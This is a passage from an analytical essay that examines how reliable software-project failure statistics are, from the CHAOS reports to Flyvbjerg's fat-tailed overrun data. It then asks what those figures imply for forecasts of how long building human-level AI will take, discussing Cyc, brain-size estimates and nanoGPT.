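Even the lower cost figure, an 89% overrun, looks high beside earlier research. Jørgensen and Moløkken found three surveys from the United States and Canada, published between 1984 and 1992, with average cost overruns of 33% or 34%. At 33%, the $10 billion project would cost $13.3 billion. Those surveys averaged over all projects, while Standish left out the successful ones, but that explains only part of the gap. Including the successful projects as overruns of zero lowers Standish's average only to about 75%.

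Jørgensen and Moløkken said that they hadn't proved the number wrong, because that would require information the Standish Group wouldn't release. But their recalculation is hard to dismiss, because it uses only figures that Standish published. Standish kept the higher reading in its paper on the 2000 survey, which described costs in 1994 as 189% *over* the original estimates.

### Failure stories

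The number applies to software projects in general only if the survey covered a fair sample of them. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked the Standish Group how it had chosen its projects, and the firm replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free. They then found a clue in a 2003 edition of the research, where Standish said that for the 1994 survey it had contacted a random sample of top IT executives and asked them to "share failure stories".

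If the Standish Group asked people for stories of failed projects, the high failure rate is unsurprising, even if it chose those people at random. Jørgensen and Moløkken suggested that later surveys may have relied less on failure stories, which would make overruns appear to fall even if projects hadn't changed.

Writers on software had long described their field as being in a "software crisis". In a 2006 column for Communications of the ACM, Robert Glass, a veteran writer on software engineering, observed that most of them relied on the same Standish study, and that other research mostly conflicted with it.

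Glass had seen something similar in the 1980s, when people supported the idea of a software crisis with a US General Accounting Office report that described a terrible rate of failure. Eventually a researcher reread the report and noticed that its authors had openly chosen projects already known to be in trouble, and people soon stopped citing it. Glass didn't claim that the CHAOS survey had the same flaw, and he admitted that nobody outside the Standish Group knew how much of its data came from requests for failure stories. He asked the firm to explain.

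He also argued that modern society depends so heavily on computers that many projects must have succeeded. This is true, but it is weak evidence about the failure rate. Cities are full of restaurants even though many new ones close, and people who eat out see only the ones that stayed open.

Soon after the column, Johnson told Hartmann that he had not asked for failures and described the original survey as a broad mass mailing, "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level". He said Standish paid participants because an unpaid survey attracts people who want to influence the result. He also said his staff phoned respondents about answers that looked wrong and removed data they didn't trust. The Standish Group's *CHAOS Manifesto 2013* (2013) describes a similar process, in which an analyst reviews every project before it enters the database.

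Some of this is reassuring about errors in individual answers, but it does little to address how respondents were chosen. A low response rate usually makes a sample less random, because the people who reply may have had unusual experiences. Johnson's denial also contradicts his own firm's published account of the invitation, and the interview doesn't resolve the conflict.

Johnson also said the methodology had "always been public", although Jørgensen and Moløkken had asked for it without success. Ten years later, Johnson and Mulder wrote that the Standish Group had allowed no outside access to its data for 22 years. They announced a consortium with Antwerp Management School that would open the database to member universities. Varajão and Trigo, writing after the 2020 edition, still listed the undisclosed method and the unexplained sample among researchers' main objections.

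Johnson told Hartmann that the sample contained companies and government bodies that use software, but no vendors, suppliers or consultants. "So Microsoft isn't in our sample," he said. The companies that develop the leading AI models would also be excluded, because they sell access to those models. The CHAOS figures describe how banks, retailers and government departments fare when they build or commission systems for their own use. Firms whose main business is making software may do better or worse.

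Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. Varajão and Trigo surveyed 193 people, mostly project managers, at firms that supplied IT projects to outside clients. About 90% rated their latest project above the middle of a seven-point success scale. But the survey asked only about completed projects, which excluded cancelled ones, and most respondents were grading work they had managed themselves. The 90% figure is no better an estimate of how often software projects succeed than one drawn from failure stories.

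A later post in Communications of the ACM called the CHAOS results "thoroughly debunked". Its author had once asked a well-known writer on software why he still used them in a talk, and the writer answered that nothing better was available. A forecaster who has no better figures would do better to admit not knowing the base rate than to use these.

### Why the overruns fell

The average cost overrun in the CHAOS reports fell from 189% in 1994 to 69% in 1998 and 45% in 2000. If these figures are right, software companies became much better at keeping to their budgets in six years, which would undermine any forecast that treats overruns as a permanent feature of software. Jørgensen and Moløkken thought such a fast change was a reason to doubt the reports' method.

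In its 1996 survey, the Standish Group found that the share of cancelled projects had risen from 31% to 40%, while cost overruns had dropped to 142%. According to InfoQ, these results worried Johnson and his colleagues so much that they held back the survey while they investigated. They concluded that companies had changed how they planned and ran projects in the mid-1990s.

In 1999, the Standish Group called 1996 a watershed year, in which managers finally admitted how serious the problem was. According to the group, they began to stop troubled projects quickly instead of letting them drag on, late and over budget. They also started smaller projects, hired professional project managers and used more standard components.

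Stopping troubled projects early would explain the 1996 results quite well. Suppose a company has ten projects, two of which are heading for overruns of 500%. If it cancels those two after a few months, it has two more cancellations, but its average no longer includes the worst overruns. This can't fully explain the 1998 results, though, because cancellations fell to 28% that year and overruns fell as well. Standish attributed those results more to smaller projects, and reported that the average project at a large company cost $1.2 million, down from $2.3 million in 1994.

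This account is plausible, and if true, it shows that managers can greatly reduce overruns by changing what they attempt. But there are simpler explanations that it doesn't rule out. The sample may have changed, as Jørgensen and Moløkken suspected, and part of the fall may come from the confusion over "189%". If the figures for 1994 and 1996 were both percentages of the estimate and the later ones weren't, the series would run 89%, 42%, 69%, 45%, 43%, a much smaller improvement. This reading of the 1996 figure is only a guess, because the published figures don't include the bands needed to test it.

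### Good forecasters with bad scores

Standish's idea of success would be a problem even if the sample were random and the definitions were clear. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) showed this in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* by applying the Standish definitions to forecasts from real organisations.

They used the ratio of forecast to actual, *f*/*a*. If a manager forecasts a cost of $8 million and the project costs $10 million, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio is 1 for a perfect forecast, below 1 for a forecast that was too low, and above 1 for one that was too high. For cost and time, the Standish definition of success requires *f*/*a* ≥ 1. For features it requires *f*/*a* ≤ 1, since a successful project delivers at least as much as its managers promised.

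The CHAOS test penalizes underestimates but not overestimates. The reports class a project that cost $10 million as challenged if its manager forecast $9.9 million, which is an excellent forecast, but as successful if the manager forecast $30 million, which is a terrible one.

The rule therefore penalises even unbiased forecasters. Their forecasts are too low about as often as they are too high, so about half of their projects will go over budget, however small the errors are. The same goes for the schedule and the features. If the three were independent, only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the projects would meet all three targets. In practice, late projects tend to be over budget too, so the success rate should fall somewhere between 12.5% and 50%. An industry of very accurate, unbiased forecasters could therefore score 16%, the success rate in Standish's 1994 CHAOS report. The large overruns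 in the bands show that the real forecasters of 1994 weren't that good, but we couldn't tell that from the success rate alone.

Eveleens and Verhoef's data showed the same effect. Organisation Y made good forecasts but had a success rate of only 35% by the Standish measure. Organisation X set its forecasts well above the probable cost of its projects and scored 67%, so a manager who compared the two by this measure would copy the worse forecaster.

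Their third case was Landmark Graphics, which makes software for the oil industry. Its forecasts were nearly always too low, and its success rate was 5.8%. When Eveleens and Verhoef reversed the errors, so that a forecast of half the actual figure became a forecast of double, the success rate rose to 94.2%, even though the errors were just as large.

Johnson told Hartmann that his staff had to watch for managers who overstate a budget to avoid failure, and he suspected padding in the few successful projects above $10 million. He treated padding as something to remove from the data, but Eveleens and Verhoef showed that the definition of success rewards it. Some of the rise in the success rate from 16% in 1994 to 37% in 2010 could come from more generous estimates rather than better work.

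Another result in the 2015 data fits this criticism. The Standish Group had advised clients for years that clear goals lead to success, but it found that 38% of projects with vague goals succeeded, compared with 22% of those with precise ones. It took this as a reason to spend less effort on clarity, though a simpler reading is that vague goals are easier to meet.

### Agreement with an estimate

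A cancellation is a more definite event than a missed estimate, so this criticism weakens the cancellation rates less than the success rates. The doubts about sampling still apply to both. Since 2002 the cancellation rates have stayed between 15% and 24%. If they are roughly right, organisations abandon, or never use, about a fifth of the systems they start. That supports a moderate form of the first premise of the argument about AI, but it does not show that the abandoned systems were impossible to build.

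When the Standish Group asked executives in 1994 why projects are cancelled, most of their reasons concerned management. The most common were incomplete requirements, lack of user involvement and lack of resources. "Didn't need it any longer" got 7.5% of the responses and "technology illiteracy" 4.3%. "Unrealistic expectations", with 9.9%, may include some attempts to build things that nobody could have built. But many of the projects were mundane, such as accounting packages and order-entry systems. One project that Standish said "was not rocket science" was a new licensing and registration system, which California's motor vehicle department cancelled in 1993 after spending $45 million on it.

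The department, like Sainsbury's, knew what its system was supposed to do. The main obstacle to human-level AI may be working out how to build it, and the CHAOS surveys contain almost no information about how long that kind of work takes.

Two of the case studies in the 1994 report involved similar reservation systems. American Airlines led CONFIRM, a $165 million project with Marriott, Hilton and Budget to build a system for booking hotels and rental cars. It collapsed and ended in a lawsuit. Hyatt built its own hotel reservation system at about the same time for $15 million, and finished early, under budget and with extra features. CONFIRM was more ambitious, so the comparison isn't exact. But Hyatt's guests were already using computerised hotel booking, so a forecaster who took CONFIRM's collapse as evidence that such booking was still many years away would have been wrong.

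## What better studies say about overruns, cancellations and size

Many studies have measured software overruns without the Standish Group's data, and most found smaller overruns than Standish reported. Before publishing their criticism of CHAOS, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys from 1984 to 2002, including the first CHAOS report, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*. They concluded that 60% to 80% of projects go over budget or finish late, and that the average overrun is probably between 30% and 40%.

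These surveys share some of CHAOS's weaknesses. None used a random sample, and the known response rates range from 22.5% to 51.4%. Many answers came from managers, who may play down their own overruns.

For *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (2004), Moløkken-Østvold (the same researcher as Moløkken) interviewed people at Norwegian software companies instead of mailing them questionnaires. He found that 76% of projects took more hours of work than estimated. The average overrun in hours was 41%, with projects for public bodies averaging 67% and projects for private clients 21%.

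The table below shows the main results, excluding those from CHAOS. The average for the Netherlands comes from *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a later survey of the same literature.

| Survey | Sample | Projects over budget | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1984 | 72 projects in 23 organisations | 61% | 34% (median) |
| United States, 1988 | 191 responses | – | 33% |
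| Netherlands, 1989 | 598 organisations | 70% | 50% |
| United States, 1991 | 112 managers and other professionals | 63% | – |
| Canada, 1992 | 89 responses | – | 33% |
| Norway, 2003 | interviews at software companies | 76% (effort) | 41% (effort) |

Some organisations do much better. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* lists three in the Netherlands, with a total of 1,091 projects, that had no overrun on average. One of the three usually spent less than its budget because its estimators estimated high. A software team can also stay within budget by leaving out features, which is harder when building a bridge.

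Delays matter more than costs for the argument about AI, and the delays in these surveys are fairly small. Moløkken-Østvold reported an average schedule overrun of 20% to 25% in the earlier surveys and 25% in Norway. With a 25% overrun, a ten-year plan would take 12.5 years, compared with 22 or 32 years under the two readings of the 1994 CHAOS figure. If the average project were a good guide, the software record would hardly change a forecast for human-level AI.

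### The worst projects

The typical project may be a poor guide, though, because software overruns have a fat tail. The 34% for 1984 is a median. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists the mean for the same 72 projects as 67%, and the worst project overran by about 525%.

In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (2011), Flyvbjerg and Budzier found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 1,471 IT projects. Most belonged to public agencies in the United States, and the average project cost $167 million. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six was what they called a black swan, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%.

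One of their examples is the clothing company Levi Strauss, which planned to replace its computer systems for less than $5 million. Walmart, a major customer, then required the new system to connect to its own. During the switchover Levi Strauss couldn't fill orders and had to close its three American distribution centres for a week. In 2008 it took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings because of the project. Much of the damage in a case like this is lost business rather than programming costs, so it is better evidence of the risk to the company than of how long the software takes to write.

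If a sixth of the projects overran by an average of 200%, they alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average overrun, more than the full 27%. The other five-sixths must therefore have come in about 8% under budget on average. *Double Whammy* (2013) proposes that projects finish far below budget because somebody cut the budget, so these results needn't mean that the managers were unusually good. *Overspend?* (2013) puts the typical cost overrun at 0% and the typical schedule overrun at 24% in a sample of public-sector projects, so a project can stay on budget and still finish late.

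### The mathematics of fat tails

The 2022 paper has the best data on extreme overruns. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked 367 firms for their records, and 29 agreed, some of them suppliers with data on many clients. They got records of US government projects through freedom of information requests. They collected data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The researchers acknowledge that firms that keep good records and share them may also run their projects better than most.

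The median project cost what its managers had estimated. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, contrary to the earlier surveys, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. To see how both can be true, let *X* be the actual cost divided by the estimate, so that *X* = 2 for a project that costs twice as much as planned. The researchers found that the largest values of *X* follow a power law, a kind of fat-tailed distribution in which

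*P*(*X* > *x*) ∝ *x*^(−*a*)

Here *P*(*X* > *x*) is the chance that the ratio exceeds *x*, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A smaller exponent *a* means that this chance shrinks more slowly as *x* grows, which gives the distribution a fatter tail.

For projects that cost more than twice their estimates, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report an exponent of 2.3 for the probability density, which describes how likely each value is. The formula above adds up the density over all values beyond *x*, which reduces the exponent by one, so *a* = 1.3.

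Suppose a project has already cost twice its estimate. The chance that its final cost will be more than four times as bad again, or eight times the estimate, is

4^(−1.3) ≈ 0.165

or about one in six. Under a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, this would practically never happen. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of projects would cost more than twice their estimates, but only about one in 120 billion of those would go on to exceed eight times. A power law also gives the same answer at every point along the tail. A project that has reached four times its estimate has the same one in six chance of passing sixteen times.

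The exponent also determines whether the average is any use. If the tail starts at *x*₀, the projects in it have an average ratio of

*a* × *x*₀ / (*a* − 1)

As *a* falls towards 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the average grows without limit. For a tail that starts at twice the estimate, the averages are:

| Tail exponent *a* | Average cost of projects in the tail, as a multiple of the estimate |
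|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 1.1 | 22 |
| 1.01 | 202 |
| 1 or less | no finite average |

The measured value of 1.3 fits the rest of the data surprisingly well. If the 495 projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimates on average and the other 4,182 came in exactly on budget, the overall average would be 1.8 times the estimate, which matches the average the researchers found.

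With a tail this fat, a single project can noticeably change the average. The largest overrun in the sample was a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 but cost $425,000. That one job adds about 6 percentage points to the average overrun of all 4,677 projects. Larger samples also tend to contain more extreme overruns. By the researchers' formula, a sample ten times as large should have a worst case about six times as bad. Two careful researchers could therefore study the same industry and report quite different averages just because one had more projects.

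The tail is even fatter for the largest overruns. When the researchers fitted the curve only to projects above a cut-off somewhere between 7 and 19 times the estimate, *a* fell below 1. They concluded that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist. This is true of the fitted curve but not literally of projects, because no organisation has unlimited money and most would cancel long before they ran out. A forecaster should therefore give a range of outcomes, with some chance of a very bad one, rather than multiply a plan by an average.

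Extreme delays are much rarer than extreme cost overruns, perhaps because a sponsor can add staff to a late project or stop it. The researchers had schedule data for 962 projects, and their result corresponds to *a* = 2.3 for projects that took at least 8% longer than planned. Half of those would take less than about 1.46 times the planned duration, and about 4% would take more than 4.3 times. At those rates, a ten-year plan that has started to slip has an even chance of finishing within about fifteen years and a 4% chance of needing more than 43. The sample contains only completed projects, so it leaves out any that ran late and were then abandoned.

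### How many projects organisations abandon

Estimates of the cancellation rate are rougher than the overrun figures. In a 2005 IEEE Spectrum article, the consultant Robert Charette wrote that organisations abandon 5% to 15% of IT projects before or shortly after delivery as hopelessly inadequate. For projects with budgets of at least $10 million, he put the failure rate at 15% to 20%. He based the second figure on several decades of consulting. That experience is relevant, but it may overstate the rate because people seldom hire a consultant for a project that is going well.

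Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru surveyed IT departments around the world online in 2005 and 2007. In *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008), they concluded that most projects deliver and that people may have exaggerated the software crisis. But when they counted both cancelled projects and completed projects that performed poorly as failures, they still thought the failure rate was high for an applied discipline.

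The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. In Cutter Consortium's *Software Project Success and Failure* (2005), which presents early results from two surveys, the rate was 27% when judged by customer satisfaction and 50% when judged by meeting the budget. El Emam analysed one of the surveys, which covered 232 completed projects. In *Performance of Poorly Performing Organizations Has Declined Even Further*, his colleague Bennatan (2008) counted an estimate as successful if it came within 10% of the result. Unlike the Standish definition, this rule doesn't reward managers for padding their budgets.

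Some alarming figures measure the share of organisations that have cancelled projects, rather than the share of projects that fail. According to ITPro's *IT project failure rife, survey finds*, 43.3% of almost 400 IT professionals said their organisation had recently cancelled IT projects. An organisation that starts eleven projects, each with a 5% chance of cancellation, has a 43% chance of cancelling at least one, so the survey is compatible with a cancellation rate at the bottom of Charette's range.

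The reasons these respondents gave are more useful for the argument about AI. About half said that business needs had changed, that the project was no longer a priority or that it didn't support the company's strategy. Another 23.4% said the project didn't deliver as promised, and 13.2% said it had gone over budget. As in the 1994 CHAOS survey, many cancellations had little to do with whether anyone could have finished the system.

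A reasonable base rate for cancellation is therefore 5% to 20%, with large projects near the top of that range. The CHAOS rates since 2002 are only a little higher, so the moderate form of premise 1 holds even without them. Overruns are common and a few are enormous, but most projects are not cancelled.

### Twenty years of large failures

Individual disasters are more memorable than these percentages. According to Charette's 2005 article, the US Federal Aviation Administration began considering a replacement for its air traffic control system in 1981. By the time it gave up in 1994, it had spent more than $2.6 billion, the predicted cost had tripled and delivery had slipped by several years. The London Stock Exchange spent seven years and $600 million on Taurus, a system for settling share trades, before scrapping it. The FBI spent $170 million on a searchable case database and never deployed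 it.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe Auto Windscreens, Britain's second-largest car glass company, which went bankrupt after falling sales, inventory problems and spending on a new IT system in late 2010. *Ending the IT Megaproject Curse* (2026), a report by Sean Boots for the think tank IRPP, describes failure as routine for massive Canadian federal IT projects. Boots wants the government to cap spending on each project and make departments split up large ones.

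These examples can't show how often projects fail. In 2004 the US government counted 1,200 civilian IT projects, together costing more than $60 billion, so even a dozen famous failures among them would be only 1% of the total. Total losses can also grow without any change in the failure rate. *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects* (Nielsen, 2025) quotes a 2025 article by Charette that describes the cost of failure to business and society as still growing. But IT spending is more than three times its 2005 level, so the waste would have more than tripled even if organisations had kept losing the same share of the money.

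The little trend data there is is consistent with Charette's judgement, in *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing*, that success rates haven't markedly improved. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in cost overruns between 2002 and 2014. Arcidiacono (2025), in *A 2025 longitudinal update*, also found that failure rates had persisted, but relied partly on comparing Standish reports, so this isn't independent confirmation. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, nearly half the respondents said that more than 30% of their organisation's technology projects ran late or over budget. BCG found no correlation between a project's method and its success, although 64% of respondents said their teams already used some version of agile development. The lack of correlation is a reason to doubt the large advantage that the Standish Group claimed for agile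 projects.

Because the record of overruns stayed the same for twenty years, forecasters can still use old projects to judge new ones. Programmers got far better tools over that period, and managers seem to have used them to attempt more ambitious systems instead of finishing the old kind on time. Or managers' estimates may have become more optimistic as the tools improved. Either would explain why overruns did not change while the software got much better.

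### Does size make projects fail?

The evidence for premise 2, that risk grows with size, is weaker than its popularity suggests. Charette wrote that large projects fail three to five times as often as small ones, but he didn't name the studies. Moløkken and Jørgensen thought most of the results they reviewed pointed to larger overruns in larger projects. In the Dutch survey, 55% of very large projects overran by more than 10%, compared with 28% of all projects. But in the 1984 American survey, small, medium and large projects were equally likely to overrun. That survey covered a narrow range of sizes, since the average project cost $103,000 and the researchers judged size by each organisation's own standards.

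Flyvbjerg and colleagues ran a better test, sorting their projects by estimated cost into three equal-sized groups and comparing the tails. All three had fat tails, with no statistically significant difference between them. Short, medium and long projects didn't differ significantly either. If premise 2 were a strong general rule, a sample of several thousand projects should have shown some sign of it.

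Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure size. Two projects might both have estimates of $10 million, but one ends up costing $5 million and the other $20 million. A researcher who sorts them by actual cost will find that the small project came in 50% under budget and the large one overran by 100%, and may conclude that size causes overruns. But the projects had the same estimated size at the start, and the second counts as large only because it overran.

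Sorting projects by estimated cost can create the opposite illusion, making large projects look safer. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million, but one manager had estimated $5 million and the other $20 million. The "small" project overran by 100%, and the "large" one came in at half its budget. Jørgensen and two colleagues examined statistical artifacts of this kind in a 2012 paper on project size. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite that paper as a reason for including projects of every size in their sample.

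These effects could be big enough to explain the conflicting results. The Dutch researchers defined very large projects as those *consuming* more than 200 person-months of work, which sounds like actual effort and would exaggerate the effect of size. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used estimates, which would understate it. The two measures can differ greatly. In the Flyvbjerg sample, the largest estimate was about $594 million, while the largest final cost was about $8.7 billion, more than 15% of the total spent on all the projects. A forecaster has only the estimate when a project starts, so the test by estimated size is more relevant to the argument about AI.

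There are still good reasons to expect size to cause trouble. Charette pointed out that attempts to fix one error often introduce others. If a program has *N* errors and each repair creates *r* new ones on average, the programmers will need *N*/(1 − *r*) repairs. For 1,000 errors, they will need 2,000 repairs if *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the work never ends. The value of *r* plausibly rises as more parts of a program depend on each other, so a project could get into serious trouble after becoming only slightly more complex.

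Flyvbjerg and colleagues explored a similar idea by simulating projects with 300 components. About half the components had no connections to others, while one was linked to 75 and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component overran and the trouble spread along the links. The total costs had a fat tail with an exponent close to the one measured in real projects. However, the simulated tail began at almost 29 times the budget, whereas the real one begins at twice the estimate, so the two are less alike than their exponents suggest. Every simulated project also had the same number of components. The result suggests that the danger comes from connections between parts, which a large project can limit.

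Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe a project at Emirates Bank that doubled in size when the bank announced a merger partway through replacing its core banking system. The team divided the work into separate modules, resisted changes to its scope and kept its people from leaving. The project finished 7% late and 18% over budget. This shows that a project can double in size without failing, but one success can't show that size is harmless, especially when the researchers chose it as a success story.

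### Projects larger than any in the sample

Even if risk grows with size, applying the trend to the largest software project ever means extending it past the data. In BCS's *a study in project failure*, only two of 214 projects were worth more than €50 million, and none more than €80 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample included one $33 billion project, but they didn't publish overruns by project size.

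Extending a trend requires a guess about its shape, and that guess can affect the result more than the data do. Suppose organisations cancel 10% of $1 million projects and 20% of $10 million projects. These figures are invented but close to Charette's. The table shows three ways the trend could continue for larger projects. The cancellation rate might level off, it might rise by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, or the odds of cancellation might rise by the same factor each time.

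| Planned cost | Rate levels off | Rate rises by 10 points | Odds rise by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $10 million | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $100 million | 20% | 30% | 36% |
| $1 billion | 20% | 40% | 56% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 50% | 74% |

All three curves fit the two observations exactly, but their estimates of the chance that a $10 billion project is cancelled range from 20% to 74%. Data on more small projects wouldn't settle which curve is right, because the curves differ only for large ones. Kassan's "effectively zero" chance of success requires a curve at least as steep as the last one, extended much further. A forecaster who accepts premise 2 could just as reasonably choose the first curve, which gives even a $10 billion project an 80% chance of success.

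## Would human-level AI be the largest software project?

Premise 3 of the argument is that human-level AI would be the largest software project ever. Whether that's true depends on how size is measured. Possible measures include the lines of code programmers write, labour in person-years (one person working for one year), cost and, for a trained system, the number of parameters in the finished model.

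In hand-written software, lines of code, staff and cost usually rise together, because more code takes more people and people cost money. With trained systems, one can grow without the others. A short program can produce a model with far more parameters than anyone could type, and most of the money may go to chips.

### Forty years of entering facts by hand

Cyc, the project to type common sense into a computer, is the longest-running attempt to write an AI by hand. Its founders meant it partly to fix the problems of large software. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wrote that large programs were limited by their brittleness in situations the builders hadn't foreseen and by the labour needed to build them. They thought programs that learned or understood language had failed to scale up for lack of general knowledge about the world, which they planned to supply over the next decade.

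Most of this knowledge was too obvious for anyone to have written down. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gave the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. The staff expected to copy similar entries and change the details rather than write every one from scratch, which would get easier as the collection grew. Lenat expected that after about a million entries, in the mid-1990s, Cyc could begin to gather knowledge by reading and machine learning.

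The table compares the early estimates with what happened. The 1995 figures come from Lenat, and the 2025 figures come from Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*.

| | Labour | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, 1985 | about 150 person-years | 30,000 encyclopedia articles |
| Estimate, 1986 | at least 1,000 person-years, probably twice that | at least 250,000 rules |
| Actual, by 1995 | about 100 person-years | about 1 million axioms |
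| Actual, by 2025 | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | 30 million rules |

Cyc's 2,000 person-years exceeded the 1985 plan by more than 1,200% and the lower 1986 estimate by 100%, but did not exceed the higher 1986 estimate. These comparisons are rough, because the 1985 plan covered only the stages before Cyc went into use, while the later total includes work for customers. Still, Cyc eventually got the labour in Lenat's higher estimate and 120 times as many rules as his minimum, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in it. More staff or more time would probably not have fixed that.

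Cyc produced working software. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described its use in finance, where it flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc would probably count as challenged by the CHAOS definitions, since its makers delivered it late, with much less than they had promised.

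Lenat warned against reading much into the number of entries in Cyc. It covered about a thousand occupations, and its staff wrote one general rule that two occupations are usually unconnected unless one is a special case of the other. Without that rule, they would have needed another million entries, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". The same knowledge can therefore take a thousand entries or a million. Lines of code have the same weakness as a measure, because a good programmer often makes a program shorter.

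Cyc wasn't the largest software project ever by any of the three measures that apply to it. Its 30 million rules are fewer than the 40 million lines that Kassan gave for Windows. IBM's OS/360 operating system took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, according to *The Mythical Man-Month* by Fred Brooks, who managed its development. Cyc's $200 million, spread over forty years, is only slightly more than the $167 million average cost of the IT projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied. A hand-written system that reached human level might have to be far larger than Cyc, but nobody knows how much larger.

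### A million lines or a quadrillion

Kurzweil tried to work out the answer from biology. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported his calculation from a conference talk in 2010. It has four steps:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which carry two bits each. That makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes in Kurzweil's rounding.
2. Much of the genome is repetitive, so a compression program could reduce it to about 50 million bytes.
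3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this comes to a million lines of code.

Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough. In another talk, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) covered, Kurzweil estimated no more than half a million. He was answering the science writer John Horgan, who had put the figure at a quadrillion, the number Kassan got by counting one line per synapse. Kurzweil's and Horgan's estimates differ by a factor of at least two billion. Kurzweil attributed the gap to redundancy, saying that the brain repeats similar patterns of connections many times.

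The biologist Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells should use them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a small protein active in the brain, which by Kurzweil's method would take up about 12 bytes. Biologists can't work out its function from those 12 bytes, so they had to discover by experiment how it interacts with other proteins. In Myers's terms, Kurzweil had mistaken the data for the program, which is the whole process of development.

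Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome, and had used the genome's size only to rebut the claim that a brain would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the cerebellum, a region involved in skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that counting the transistors in an Intel processor reveals nothing about how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it. He also objected that neurons of the same type differ in important ways that the genome doesn't specify.

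Myers is right that 25 million bytes isn't the size of a complete program. A genome produces a brain only inside a living cell, so a programmer growing a simulated brain from it would also have to write code for the chemistry. Neither Myers nor Kurzweil estimated how long that code would be. But Myers's objection doesn't justify the quadrillion figure either. If the differences between neurons arise from development and experience, programmers don't have to enter them by hand, provided that someone can write a program that produces them. Kurzweil said that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it, so his million lines correspond to Turing's child program before its education.

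A short program can also be very hard to find. At Turing's rate of 1,000 binary digits a day, writing 25 million bytes would take about 550 person-years, less than a fifth of the 3,000 in his plan. That covers only writing down a program that somebody has already worked out. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of that length, and almost all of them do nothing useful. If the brain's design is that compact, most of the work will be research, and a line count can't predict how long research takes.

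### The length of real programs

A million lines would be a small program by commercial standards. Google's shared code repository held about two billion lines in January 2015, according to an article by the Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg. That is fifty times Kassan's figure for Windows and two thousand times Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. The repository contains many separate products, so it isn't one project in the usual sense, but the products share a great deal of code. The two billion lines accumulated over more than fifteen years while the existing products kept running, and nobody had to plan them in advance.

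Programs that train language models can be short. The main code of nanoGPT, a public example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is two files of about 300 lines each, one that defines the model and one that trains it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about four days on a single machine with eight chips. That version has 124 million parameters, or about 200,000 for every line in the two files. The size of the system therefore depends heavily on whether the parameters are counted as program or data, a distinction Kassan called unimportant.

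Those 600 lines leave out a lot. They depend on PyTorch, a far larger library that other programmers wrote, to do the arithmetic and run the chips. They also need text that someone has already collected. The finished model can continue a passage of writing, but it can't hold a conversation, and the only test of its quality is how well it predicts the next piece of text. In 2025 Karpathy published nanochat, which has about 8,000 lines and adds training for conversation, a set of evaluations and a web page where users can talk to the model.

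A leading developer needs much more code. Its programmers have to filter enormous amounts of text, spread a training run over many thousands of chips, and restart the run when some of them break. They also have to test the model for dangerous abilities and build products that huge numbers of people can use at once. The leading companies keep most of this code private, so outsiders can't count it. If it were a thousand times as long as nanochat, it would have 8 million lines, a fifth as many as Windows.

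| Program | Lines that people wrote, or would have to write |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT | about 600 |
| nanochat | about 8,000 |
| Brain design, Kurzweil's estimates | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Cyc | 30 million (rules) |
| Windows, Kassan's figure | 40 million |
| Google's repository, 2015 | about 2 billion |
| Brain simulation, Kassan's and Horgan's estimates | 1 quadrillion |

Human-level AI would set a record for hand-written lines only if it needed something like the imagined brain simulation in the table's last row. Counting parameters instead of lines changes the ranking. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 500 times the number of lines in Google's repository. If parameters count as program at all, the largest AI models are already larger than every program in the table that people have written. The brain simulation would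 still be a thousand times larger than those models. But programmers didn't choose the parameters one at a time, and none of the studies of failed projects sorted its projects by parameters.

### How many people it takes

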